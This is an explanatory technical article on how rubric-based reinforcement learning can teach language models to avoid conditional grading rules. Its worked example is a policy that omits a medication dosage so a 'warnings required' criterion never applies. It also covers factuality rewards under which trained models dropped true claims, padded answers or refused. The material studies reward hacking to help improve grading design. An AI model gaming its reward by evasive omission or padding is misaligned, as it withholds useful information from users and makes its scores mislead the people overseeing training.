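# Conditional grading rules that a model can avoid by leaving content out

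## Rules that apply only when an answer contains something

A conditional grading rule applies to an answer only when some condition holds, as in "If the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings." AI developers use such rules to grade answers when training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this example, the condition depends on what the answer contains, so the model can comply either by giving the dosage with the warnings or by leaving the dosage out. An answer without the dosage is of little use to somebody who asked how much of a medicine to take. Whether training pushes a model toward such omissions depends on how the grading works.

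### How a model trains on a rubric

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward those that earned more. A program can often check answers and supply the reward for mathematics and code, but not for medical advice. For tasks like that, developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model grade answers against it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says this has become a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers.

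Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. It gives each possible answer a probability, and training changes those probabilities. If answers without dosages score better, the policy can drift toward leaving dosages out without any plan or motive to do so.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a clear version of the procedure. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (sixteen, in their experiments).
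2. A second language model, the *judge*, reads each answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. A weighted sum combines the marks into one reward.
4. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The weighted sum is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one criterion of each sort, an answer that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. They also tried handing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, which did somewhat better in their tests. That version is harder to analyse for present purposes, because the treatment of a conditional rule then disappears into the judge's general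 impression of the answer.

The usual algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each sampled answer against the average for the group of answers to the same prompt, then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, stresses that the signal is entirely relative. Anything that raises or lowers every answer's reward by the same amount therefore has no effect on the policy.

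Many experiments in this field train or test on HealthBench. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes it as 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a physician-created rubric of weighted criteria for what a response should do and what it should avoid.

### Who controls the condition

Conditions in a rubric can prevent unfair penalties. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which makes sense mainly when the response gives clinical advice. If the judge applies the penalty to every response, one that only explains how to find a clinic loses points for no good reason. Adding "if the response gives clinical advice" to the rule prevents this.

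A rule's condition can concern the user's request, the operator's instructions or the answer itself. Lv and colleagues describe a criterion with a condition on the request, which activates certain safety penalties if the user is asking for personal medical advice. The operator is the company that builds a product on the model and gives it standing instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* places such developers in a chain of command with OpenAI and users. In an invented example of an operator condition, the answer must give doses per kilogram of body weight if the operator has described its users as nurses. The dosage-and-warnings rule depends on what the answer contains.

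A policy can control whether a rule's condition is met only when the condition concerns the answer, because the request and the operator's instructions are already there when it starts to write. (In a long conversation, earlier answers can influence what the user asks next, but a training prompt is normally fixed text.) This difference matters more in GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same request under the same instructions. A condition on the request or instructions holds for every answer in the group or for none, while a condition on the answer can hold for some and not others. The comparison can then reward an answer for avoiding the rule. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and it doesn't depend on what the rule is about.

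An operator can easily write a rule that lets the model control whether it applies. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes formatting rules that apply only when the model uses Markdown, for example. A small change of wording can also move control from the user to the model. The model can't change whether "the user asks for clinical advice", but if the rule instead applies when "the response gives clinical advice", the model can escape it by being vague.

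A *response-triggered criterion* applies only if the answer itself contains certain content. For example, a criterion might require an answer that gives a dosage to also give warnings. The dosage is the *trigger*, the content that makes the criterion apply. Giving warnings is the *obligation*, what the answer must then do.

### Two ways to satisfy "if A then B"

In elementary logic, "if A, B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. It is equivalent to "not-A or B", so either doing B or not doing A makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* describes this account and a rival one, on which a conditional command is a command to do B that takes effect if A turns out to be true and lapses if A is false. It compares such a command to a form with the question "If you have children, how many children do you have?", where a childless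 person writes "not applicable".

For the dosage rule, the two accounts give these verdicts:

| Answer | Textbook logic | Lapsing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage with warnings | met | met |
| Dosage without warnings | not met | not met |
| Warnings but no dosage | met | not applicable |
| Neither | met | not applicable |

The encyclopedia compares the two accounts using an example. A doctor tells a nurse to change a patient's dressing in the morning if the patient is still alive, and the nurse smothers the patient. Under textbook logic, the nurse can claim to have carried out the order, because he made "the patient is not alive, or the dressing is changed" true. Defenders of textbook logic reply that every order comes with a tacit understanding of which ways of obeying are reasonable. The encyclopedia treats this reply as a stretch and favors the lapsing account.

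The defenders' reply helps even less with rubrics, because a weighted sum contains no tacit understandings. An answer that omits the dosage loses no points unless another criterion penalizes the omission. The lapsing account doesn't settle the matter either. It stops the nurse from claiming that he obeyed the order about the dressing, but it still doesn't count him as having disobeyed it. A policy's incentives then depend on whether the grading scheme awards full credit for a lapsed rule, awards none, or drops the criterion from the sum.

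A *vacuous pass* is full credit on a conditional criterion because its trigger is absent. Ordinary instructions to judges can lead to it. *RuACT* (2026), which trains policies on rubrics, gives its judge the sample response "Apples are red" and explains that the criterion "Does not mention strawberries" counts as present because strawberries never come up. That is correct for a plain ban. The example isn't about conditional rules, but a judge that applies the same reasoning to "if the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings" will pass every answer without a dosage.

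A model can still avoid the rule by leaving content out if the rule is rewritten as a penalty. For example, a criterion might deduct points if an answer "gives dosages without warnings". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, instructs the judge to check only whether the response contains the fault a penalty describes, and to deduct nothing if it does not. With those instructions, an answer without dosages would lose no points on this criterion.

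Some schemes go further and pay for faults avoided. In the formula of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an answer earns the full weight of each negative criterion it steers clear of. That looks more generous to omission than merely declining to deduct. Under GRPO it comes to the same thing, as a line of algebra shows. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the fault is there and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be its negative weight. Then

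$$\sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k) \;=\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k| \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} w_k g_k$$

The left side is the reward for faults avoided. The right side is the ordinary deduction plus a constant that every answer to the prompt receives. GRPO compares answers within a group, which cancels the constant. As usually implemented, it also rescales the rewards by their spread within the group, which cancels any difference in the divisor, provided the divisor is the same for every answer.

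*Trigger avoidance* is leaving out useful content so that an obligation never applies. The opposite failure, *over-triggering*, is adding unnecessary content to earn credit for the obligation attached to it. A policy can gain from this when a scheme gives credit only if the trigger and the obligation both appear. For example, it might mention a dosage nobody needs and attach warnings to it. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that rewards for covering a rubric produce answers with more unnecessary or incorrect content. Their experiments measured padding in general and did not isolate conditional rules, so they make over-triggering plausible but don't demonstrate it.

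### Judge errors and justified omissions

A judge can be wrong about whether a rule applies, and the resulting scores may look just like trigger avoidance. For example, a rule might require warnings in any answer that gives a dosage. If an answer recommends two tablets every six hours, a judge that sees no milligrams might decide that it gives no dosage and pass it. The answer then gets the same reward as one that left the dosage out, even though it gave the user a dosage without the warnings.

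Judges make errors often enough to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges they used in training with a panel of three stronger models, and found 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. In 36.0% of these cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, it credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, and in the rest it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. Stronger judges did much better. On medical prompts, the share of newly awarded credits that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

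Trigger avoidance is a fault in the rule, so improving the judge cannot remove it. A judge that passes an answer without dosages under the dosage rule has read the answer correctly and applied the rule as written. Trigger avoidance therefore belongs among the limitations of rubric design, which Mahmoud and colleagues separate from judge failures. With such design limitations, even strong judges that follow the rubric prefer answers that judges without it rate worse overall.

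The two problems can still overlap. If a judge regularly overlooks dosages given as a number of tablets, training may favour that phrasing, and the same judge would then count fewer dosages even if the model included just as many. Measuring trigger avoidance therefore requires a way to count triggers that doesn't rely on that judge.

Leaving out a dosage can also be right. A user who asks what ibuprofen is for doesn't need one. If a parent asks how much to give a baby but doesn't mention the baby's weight, it may be better to ask for the weight than to give a number. The dosage rule doesn't apply to either answer. Because some omissions are appropriate, a single answer without a dosage is weak evidence that the model is avoiding the rule.

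The useful measure is the *trigger rate*, the share of answers that contain the trigger on prompts where a good answer would contain it. If the rate falls while a policy trains on the dosage rule, but not in a matching run without the rule, trigger avoidance is the likely explanation. Choosing the prompts is difficult because someone has to decide which questions call for a dosage before looking at the policy's answers, and clinicians may well disagree on a case like the baby's.

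## A worked example: the rule that dosages need warnings

A user asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take for a headache, and the rubric includes the criterion "If the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings." The policy can give the dose with warnings, give it without them, or omit the dose. The calculation below uses hypothetical point values to compare the expected reward of each choice.

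### When leaving the dose out pays

Four quantities matter:

- $v$ is the credit for giving the dose. It comes from a separate criterion, such as "states the usual adult dose".
- $c$ is the cost of adding warnings. A length penalty creates such a cost, and so does a length limit if the warnings displace content that would have earned points.
- $w$ is the penalty for giving a dose without adequate warnings.
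- $q$ is the probability that warnings pass when the policy tries to write them.

If the rest of the answer is the same in every case, its score cancels out, so an answer without a dose can count as zero.

| Answer | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| No dose | $0$ |
| Dose with attempted warnings | $v - c - w(1-q)$ |
| Dose without warnings | $v - w$ |

Leaving the dose out therefore pays best when

$$v < c + w(1-q) \quad\text{and}\quad v < w$$

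If $v=2$, $c=1$, $w=5$ and $q=0.9$, a dose with warnings scores $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a dose without them scores $-3$, so the policy does best by giving both the dose and the warnings.

Now suppose the rule's author sees some answers with poor warnings and raises the penalty to 12. The expected value of a dose with warnings is then $2 - 1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so leaving the dose out becomes the best choice. The heavier penalty lowers the value of a dose without warnings to $-10$, but it also applies to the one in ten answers whose attempted warnings fail. Raising $v$ to 3 makes a dose with warnings worthwhile again, at 0.8.

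With $v=2$, $c=1$ and $q=0.9$, the best choice changes twice as the penalty grows:

| Penalty $w$ | Answer that pays best |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.1 | Dose without warnings |
| From about 1.1 to 10 | Dose with warnings |
| Above 10 | No dose |

At the lower boundary, the expected penalty that the warnings avoid, $qw$, equals the reward lost by including them, $c$. The upper boundary is $(v-c)/(1-q)$, which depends heavily on how reliably the policy writes warnings that pass. Raising $q$ to 0.95 doubles it to 20. If no criterion rewards the dose, $v$ is zero and the middle range disappears. Any penalty then makes omission the best choice, however good the warnings are.

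### What the quantities look like in practice

A rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues strongly favors giving the dose. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The rubric awards 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and deducts 1 point for not mentioning the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. With $v=5$ and $w=1$, a dose without the warning scores 4 points more than no dose. The gap is much narrower with the weights they used for weighted-sum training, which were 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.9 for a pitfall (a criterion about an error to avoid). With those weights, a dose without the warning still scores higher than no dose, but it would score lower if the pitfall weight were doubled.

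HealthBench's length adjustment gives a rough idea of how much warnings could lower a score. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, lowers scores on the benchmark's hard subset by 0.0000784 for every character beyond 2,000. At that rate, 300 characters of warnings would lower a score by about 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly half a point on a 20-point rubric. The report uses the adjustment to compare finished models, but a developer who put the same formula into a training reward would be setting $c$, the penalty for including warnings.

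The reward that Ryu and colleagues propose to discourage padding can penalize warnings more heavily. It combines coverage of the rubric with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. Four sentences of warnings therefore get a quarter each, and all may fall below the threshold for counting as necessary. Suppose an answer has coverage of 0.8, and 8 of its 10 sentences count. Adding four warning sentences that don't count lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.57. With coverage and precision weighted equally, the reward falls from 0.80 to 0.67, before including any credit for the warnings. A single sentence covering the warnings would reduce the reward far less.

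The pass probability $q$ depends on both the policy's warnings and the judge. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, collected three verdicts from the same judge on each criterion and found that, on average, 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus. If that were the only reason warnings failed, and the dose and its warnings earned a net 1 point before any penalty, the penalty would have to exceed about 79 points for omitting the dose to score higher on average. Random judge error is therefore unlikely to cause much omission by itself. But repeated verdicts can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time, and a policy early in training may write bad warnings.

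### How to score a rule that doesn't apply

In the payoffs so far, the rule is a pure penalty, so an answer without a dose neither gains nor loses. *RuACT* handles negative weights this way.

A vacuous pass adds $w$ to each of the three payoffs, so a dose with warnings earns $v - c + qw$ on average. The incentive doesn't change, because every answer receives the same constant. The same is true of the credit for avoided faults that Gunjal et al. and Yazdani et al. give.

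If the criterion instead counts as failed when there is no dose, omission earns 0, while a dose with warnings still earns $v - c + qw$. Suppose the user only asked what ibuprofen is for, so $v$ is zero. With $w=5$, $q=0.9$ and $c=1$, a response that over-triggers by adding an unrequested dose and warnings earns 3.5 points.

A third option is to remove the criterion from the sum and divide by the remaining weights. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, has a setting that does this for criteria its judge marks as not applicable. Let an answer earn $S$ of $D$ points on the other criteria. Ignoring $v$ and $c$ for the moment, giving the dose with warnings raises the expected score only if

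$$\frac{S + qw}{D + w} > \frac{S}{D}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q > \frac{S}{D}$$

Including a dose raises the expected score only if the warnings pass at a higher rate than the answer's average on everything else. If the warnings are worth $w=5$ points and pass with probability $q=0.7$, adding a dose to an answer with 8 of 10 points elsewhere lowers its expected score from 0.80 to $11.5/15$, or 0.77. With 5 of 10 points elsewhere, the expected score rises from 0.50 to 0.57. So a policy that gets better at the rest of the rubric, but no better at warnings, can start to score higher by leaving out the dose.

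Putting $v$ and $c$ back gives one formula for all the conventions. Omission beats a dose with warnings when

$$v < c + w(b - q)$$

where $b$ is 1 for a vacuous pass or pure penalty, $S/D$ for removal and 0 for counting the rule as failed. The table uses $w=12$, $c=1$ and $q=0.9$, the values at which a dose worth 2 points was not worth giving.

| Treatment when there is no dose | $b$ | Credit above which the dose pays |
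|---|---|---|
| Vacuous pass or pure penalty | 1 | 2.2 |
| Removed, with 80% earned elsewhere | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Counted as failed | 0 | −9.8 |

A negative figure means the policy gains from giving a dose even if another criterion deducts points for it. Removal is nearly neutral here only because 0.8 happens to be near 0.9.

Removal also relies on the judge to decide when a rule applies. In a test of *Autorubric* on 100 items, the judge marked a criterion as not applicable 16 times, and the reference labels agreed in only six of those cases. The judge missed three of the nine cases that the labels marked as not applicable. The test didn't involve dosages, so the rates may not carry over, but a judge that made such mistakes here would sometimes fail to apply the rule to a response that gives a dose without warnings.

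### Eight sampled answers

The formulas show which answer gets the highest reward on average. But GRPO works from a handful of samples, and what it reinforces depends on how well the policy currently writes warnings.

Suppose that $v=2$ and $c=1$ as before, the penalty is 4, and the policy is early in training, with warnings that pass half the time. It writes eight answers to the ibuprofen question, four of which leave out the dose. The average reward across all eight is $(0 + 2 - 6)/8 = -0.5$.

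| Answers | Reward of each | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|
| Four with no dose | 0 | +0.5 |
| Two with a dose and warnings that pass | 1 | +1.5 |
| Two with a dose and warnings that fail | −3 | −2.5 |

The last column, called the *advantage*, sets the direction and strength of the update. Some versions of the algorithm use only this subtraction, including the one described in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, here 1.5, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

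The update makes all four answers that omit the dose more likely, even though they scored zero, because the failed warnings pulled the average below zero. The four answers that give a dose have a combined advantage of −2. But under the same scoring, a policy whose warnings passed 90% of the time would average 0.6 by giving the dose, and giving it would score higher on average than omitting it at any pass rate above 75%.

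Answers whose warnings passed are reinforced most strongly, so the dose won't necessarily disappear. If the policy can quickly learn what separates good warnings from bad ones, $q$ rises past 0.75, and including a dose then raises the average score. If the difference is hard to learn, or comes from erratic judging, the policy mostly learns that answers with doses score badly, and it may stop giving doses before its warnings improve.

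*KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar bias when training models to say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining scored above the group's average. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained 6.0% of the time with prompting alone and 53.6% after training with this reward. Its share of correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%, whereas training that rewarded correct answers and penalized nothing raised it to 56.3%. Failed warnings could have the same effect in a dosage group as wrong answers had here, but this is an inference because the experiment had no conditional rule.

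### Why the dose may not come back

Once all eight answers leave out the dose, they all receive 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. In a real rubric the answers would still differ on other criteria, so training would continue, but the dosage rule and the credit for the dose would both cancel out. Even if the policy could by now write excellent warnings, the group's rewards would not reflect this unless at least one sample contained a dose.

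Samples that give the dose soon become rare. If the policy gives the dose 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight samples contain at least one that does. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups do.

Psychologists and economists call a version of this the *hot stove effect*, after the idea that one burn can keep someone away from stoves for good. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's true average payoff is zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the early results were good but only once more if they were bad. The learner's final estimate is too low on average, because the later tries correct bad early luck less than good early luck. GRPO keeps no running estimate, but lowering the probability of giving the dose similarly reduces how often the policy tries giving it.

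Many training set-ups include a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. If the reference model gave doses, this penalty might lead the policy to give them again. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined mathematics problems on which all 512 attempts succeeded or all failed, and found that the penalty, rather than the reward, dominated the updates.

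The trouble is that the pull fades. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyzed policies that choose between answering and abstaining. Their scoring awards 1 for a correct answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The eight-answer example has the same structure with $\lambda = 3$, if "answering" means giving the dose and "wrong" means that the warnings fail. Let $p$ be the probability of answering, $u$ its log-odds, $u_0$ the log-odds in the reference model, $m$ the expected payoff of answering, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. The average push on $u$ is

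$$p(1-p)\,\big[\,m - \beta(u - u_0)\,\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the effects of both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times, so both effects shrink together as answering becomes rare.

In their analysis, a policy that could adjust each prompt separately would stop answering only where answering loses points. This collapse requires both that answering loses points on average across the training prompts and that decisions on different prompts depend on shared parameters. Losses on hard prompts can then make the policy less likely to answer easy ones. For dosages, this suggests that a policy that writes poor warnings for chemotherapy drugs might also stop giving doses for ibuprofen.

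The researchers tested the prediction by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of trivia questions that it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. They then looked at 500 held-out questions that it still answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of the model answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on some prompts can stop a model from giving good answers to others. In these experiments, however, the model's first word alone determined whether it answered, which is a much simpler choice than leaving one number out of a paragraph.

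### How permanent the lock-in is

A larger model in the same study, with 7 billion parameters, eventually recovered. In a single run, it almost stopped answering by step 10, stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps, and returned to a median of 1.0 by step 7,900. A training run of a few hundred steps would have ended before the recovery.

Standard GRPO also weakens the lock-in in one respect. Suppose seven answers omit the dose and one gives it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the lone answer an advantage of $+2.65$ if its warnings pass and $-2.65$ if they fail, whether the penalty was 4 or 400. Che and colleagues show that the break-even pass rate in this case drops to 50% for any penalty. In the dosage example, if the policy's warnings pass 60% of the time, training would make doses less frequent while they are common, because 60% is below the 75% break-even rate, but more frequent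 on average once they are rare. By their analysis, the dose would settle at a low rate, set by the group size, instead of vanishing.

Evidence from ordinary rubric training points the same way. *RuACT* tracked 931 criteria that none of a model's eight sampled answers met before training. After 200 steps of plain GRPO, 35.02% of them were met by at least one of eight new answers. Sampling 64 answers per prompt from the original model had recovered only about 21%. Learning on other prompts may have carried over, which would mean that shared parameters can spread recovery as well as collapse. But penalties hadn't removed this content during training, as they would have removed the dose, and recovery might be harder in that case.

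Even so, a policy that has stopped including doses by default might still give them readily when the prompt explicitly requires them. In a separate test on 100 such unmet criteria, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%.

### Assumptions that could change the result

The calculation assumes that the dose and the warnings affect no other criteria. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer can also earn 4 points for explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first, an explanation that makes little sense without a dose. Such credit raises the effective $v$. A general criterion that rewards safety advice would lower $c$, possibly below zero.

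It also assumes a single value of $q$. With $v=2$, $c=1$ and $w=12$, the break-even pass rate is about 92%. A policy might exceed that for ibuprofen but fall short of it for a drug with complicated interactions. If it can distinguish the two cases, it will keep the easy doses and drop the ones that need the most careful warnings. The average trigger rate over all prompts could then look acceptable even though the policy withholds those doses.

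Another assumption is that the same definition of a dose applies to both criteria. "Take the amount on the packet" might earn credit for stating the dose without triggering the warnings rule. That answer would gain $v$ without losing $c$ or $w$, a higher payoff than any row of the payoff table. Training could then favor stating a dose vaguely over leaving it out.

Finally, the formulas apply only if the reward adds up points. A judge that gives one overall rating may mark down an unhelpful answer even if no criterion mentions the dose. A veto also changes the calculation. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed pitfall violation cancels the credit from the answer and from all the positive criteria. Under the dosage rule, a veto like this would remove everything the answer had earned. With $v=2$, $c=1$ and $q=0.9$, an answer with 8 points elsewhere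 keeps those 8 points if it omits the dose. If it includes the dose and warnings, it has a 90% chance of 10 points and a 10% chance of none, so its expected score after subtracting $c$ is also 8. The more points an answer has elsewhere, the more it could lose by including the dose, and an answer with more than 8 would do better to leave it out.

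## Rewards that require claims to be true or cited

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, so developers have built rewards that check whether evidence supports each factual claim in an answer. This rule applies only to claims the answer makes, so a model can avoid it by leaving claims out. Researchers have repeatedly trained models under this rule and often counted the claims before and after training, so there is far more direct evidence about it than about the dosage rule.

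### Why the share of true claims favors short answers

The usual measure is *factual precision*, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. One language model splits the answer into separate claims, and another checks each claim against search results. An answer with one supported claim and no others scores 1.0, while an answer with sixteen supported claims out of twenty scores 0.8, even though it tells the reader much more.

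A claim that the policy leaves out counts in neither the numerator nor the denominator, like a criterion that a grading scheme drops because it doesn't apply. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if its probability of being true exceeds $F/T$, the precision of the rest of the answer.

As a policy drops its less certain claims, the remaining ones also need a higher probability of being true to avoid lowering its expected precision. Suppose a policy could make four claims, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 of being true. Making all four gives an expected precision of 0.91. Dropping the least certain raises it to about 0.95, and dropping the next raises it to 0.97. The policy scores best by making only the first claim, even though all four were probably worth telling the reader.

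### A reward for truth, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before answering questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. A response in the wrong format scored −1, and any other response scored

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

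The first term is almost the same as precision, but the researchers added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term increases with each supported claim, by less each time, which discourages answers with few supported claims. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, which discourages answers that stray from the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

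The 1 in the denominator has a larger effect than its stated purpose suggests, because it favors longer answers. One true claim out of one now scores 0.50, while sixteen out of twenty score $16/21$, or 0.76. The benefit of adding true claims shrinks quickly, since answers with 1, 5 and 20 claims, all true, score 0.50, 0.83 and 0.95. A policy can still gain by cutting doubtful claims from a long answer, but no longer by reducing the answer to one safe sentence.

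Chen and colleagues trained models with different combinations of the terms to see what each term did, and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
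| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on the precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 and cut unsupported ones by more than half, so it didn't strip out detail. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which says that models trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter answers. The added 1 may explain the difference, but the table includes no run on plain $F/T$ to test this.

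The answers became less relevant instead. The win rate fell to 43.5%, and adding the detail term lowered it to 36.9%, because the model included more general statements that were true but had less to do with the question. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. The researchers chose the version with $\lambda=0$ as their main model, which leaves out the detail term, so that term did not cause the model's gain in detail.

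An earlier stage of the same project gives better evidence that selecting for precision reduces detail. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had the original model write ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the most precise one. The average number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, though fine-tuning also taught the model a new reasoning format, which could account for part of the drop. In another method, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used only pairs of similar length because more factual answers tended to be shorter, and the model could otherwise learn simply to write shorter answers.

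### Training that made answers too brief

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward, and their models did include less content. A long answer earned 1 point if evidence supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. The reward then subtracted up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for thin content.

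The deduction for thin content might be too small to offset the advantage of making fewer claims. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. A five-claim answer then has a 77% chance of being entirely true, and a twenty-claim answer only 36%. With the full 0.2 deduction for thinness, the short answer still averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one. The deduction would have to exceed about 0.42 for the long answer to average more.

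A refusal scores even better on this measure. The judge's instructions exempt disclaimers from needing support, so an answer that only says "I don't know" passes because it has no claims that need support. The researchers' accuracy measure for long answers also counts a refusal as correct.

They tested two models on questions about a supplied document (Facts Grounding), biographies (FactScore) and general factual topics (LongFact). The last column below estimates the number of true claims in an average answer by multiplying their figures for average claim count and claim accuracy.

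| Model and benchmark | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | True claims per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 → 5.4 | 85.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FactScore | 19.7 → 11.3 | 19.1% → 27.2% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 91.2% | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FactScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
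| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |

In five of the six cases, training removed true claims along with false ones. The exception is Qwen3-4B on biographies, where false claims fell from about 12 per answer to 2 while true claims increased. Refusals explain part of the lower counts. People who checked the biography answers found that the trained Qwen model refused about 30% of the questions and the MiMo model about 20%.

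Wang and colleagues call the overly brief answers an evasive strategy, and they tried two other rewards to restore detail. One used a judge to compare each new answer with an answer from the model before training, and gave the new answer a point if the judge preferred it as more informative, regardless of accuracy. This barely changed the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the old answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept preferring the new ones, however short they were. If so, nearly every answer in a GRPO group would have earned the same point, so the reward would have had little effect on training.

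The other reward was the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the old answer made twenty claims, each claim in the new one adds 0.05, up to twenty claims. This did restore length, probably because the reward doesn't depend on a judge's overall preference and because a slightly longer answer gets a slightly higher reward. In the payoff formula for the dosage rule, it corresponds to raising $v$, the credit for giving the content. But false claims raise the ratio as much as true ones, and models trained with it had the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks.

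### Delaying the penalty until the answer is good

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in training a medical model, whose reward combines a rubric score with a penalty for the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support. The paper identifies two ways a policy can exploit the simplest version of this reward. The policy can pad its answers with correct but unimportant statements, which lowers the share of unsupported claims without fixing any errors. It can also become overly cautious and shorten its answers, which the paper calls *penalty-induced conservatism*.

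Their remedy has two parts. To counter padding, they group claims that mean the same thing and give more weight to those closest in meaning to the answer's own sentences. To counter caution, they multiply the penalty by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rubric score:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g\,R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)/0.2}}$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and $R_{\text{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of unsupported claims. The gate is below 0.01 at a rubric score of 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. Errors barely lower the reward of an answer that does poorly on the rubric, so the policy can learn to write complete answers before factual mistakes reduce its reward much.

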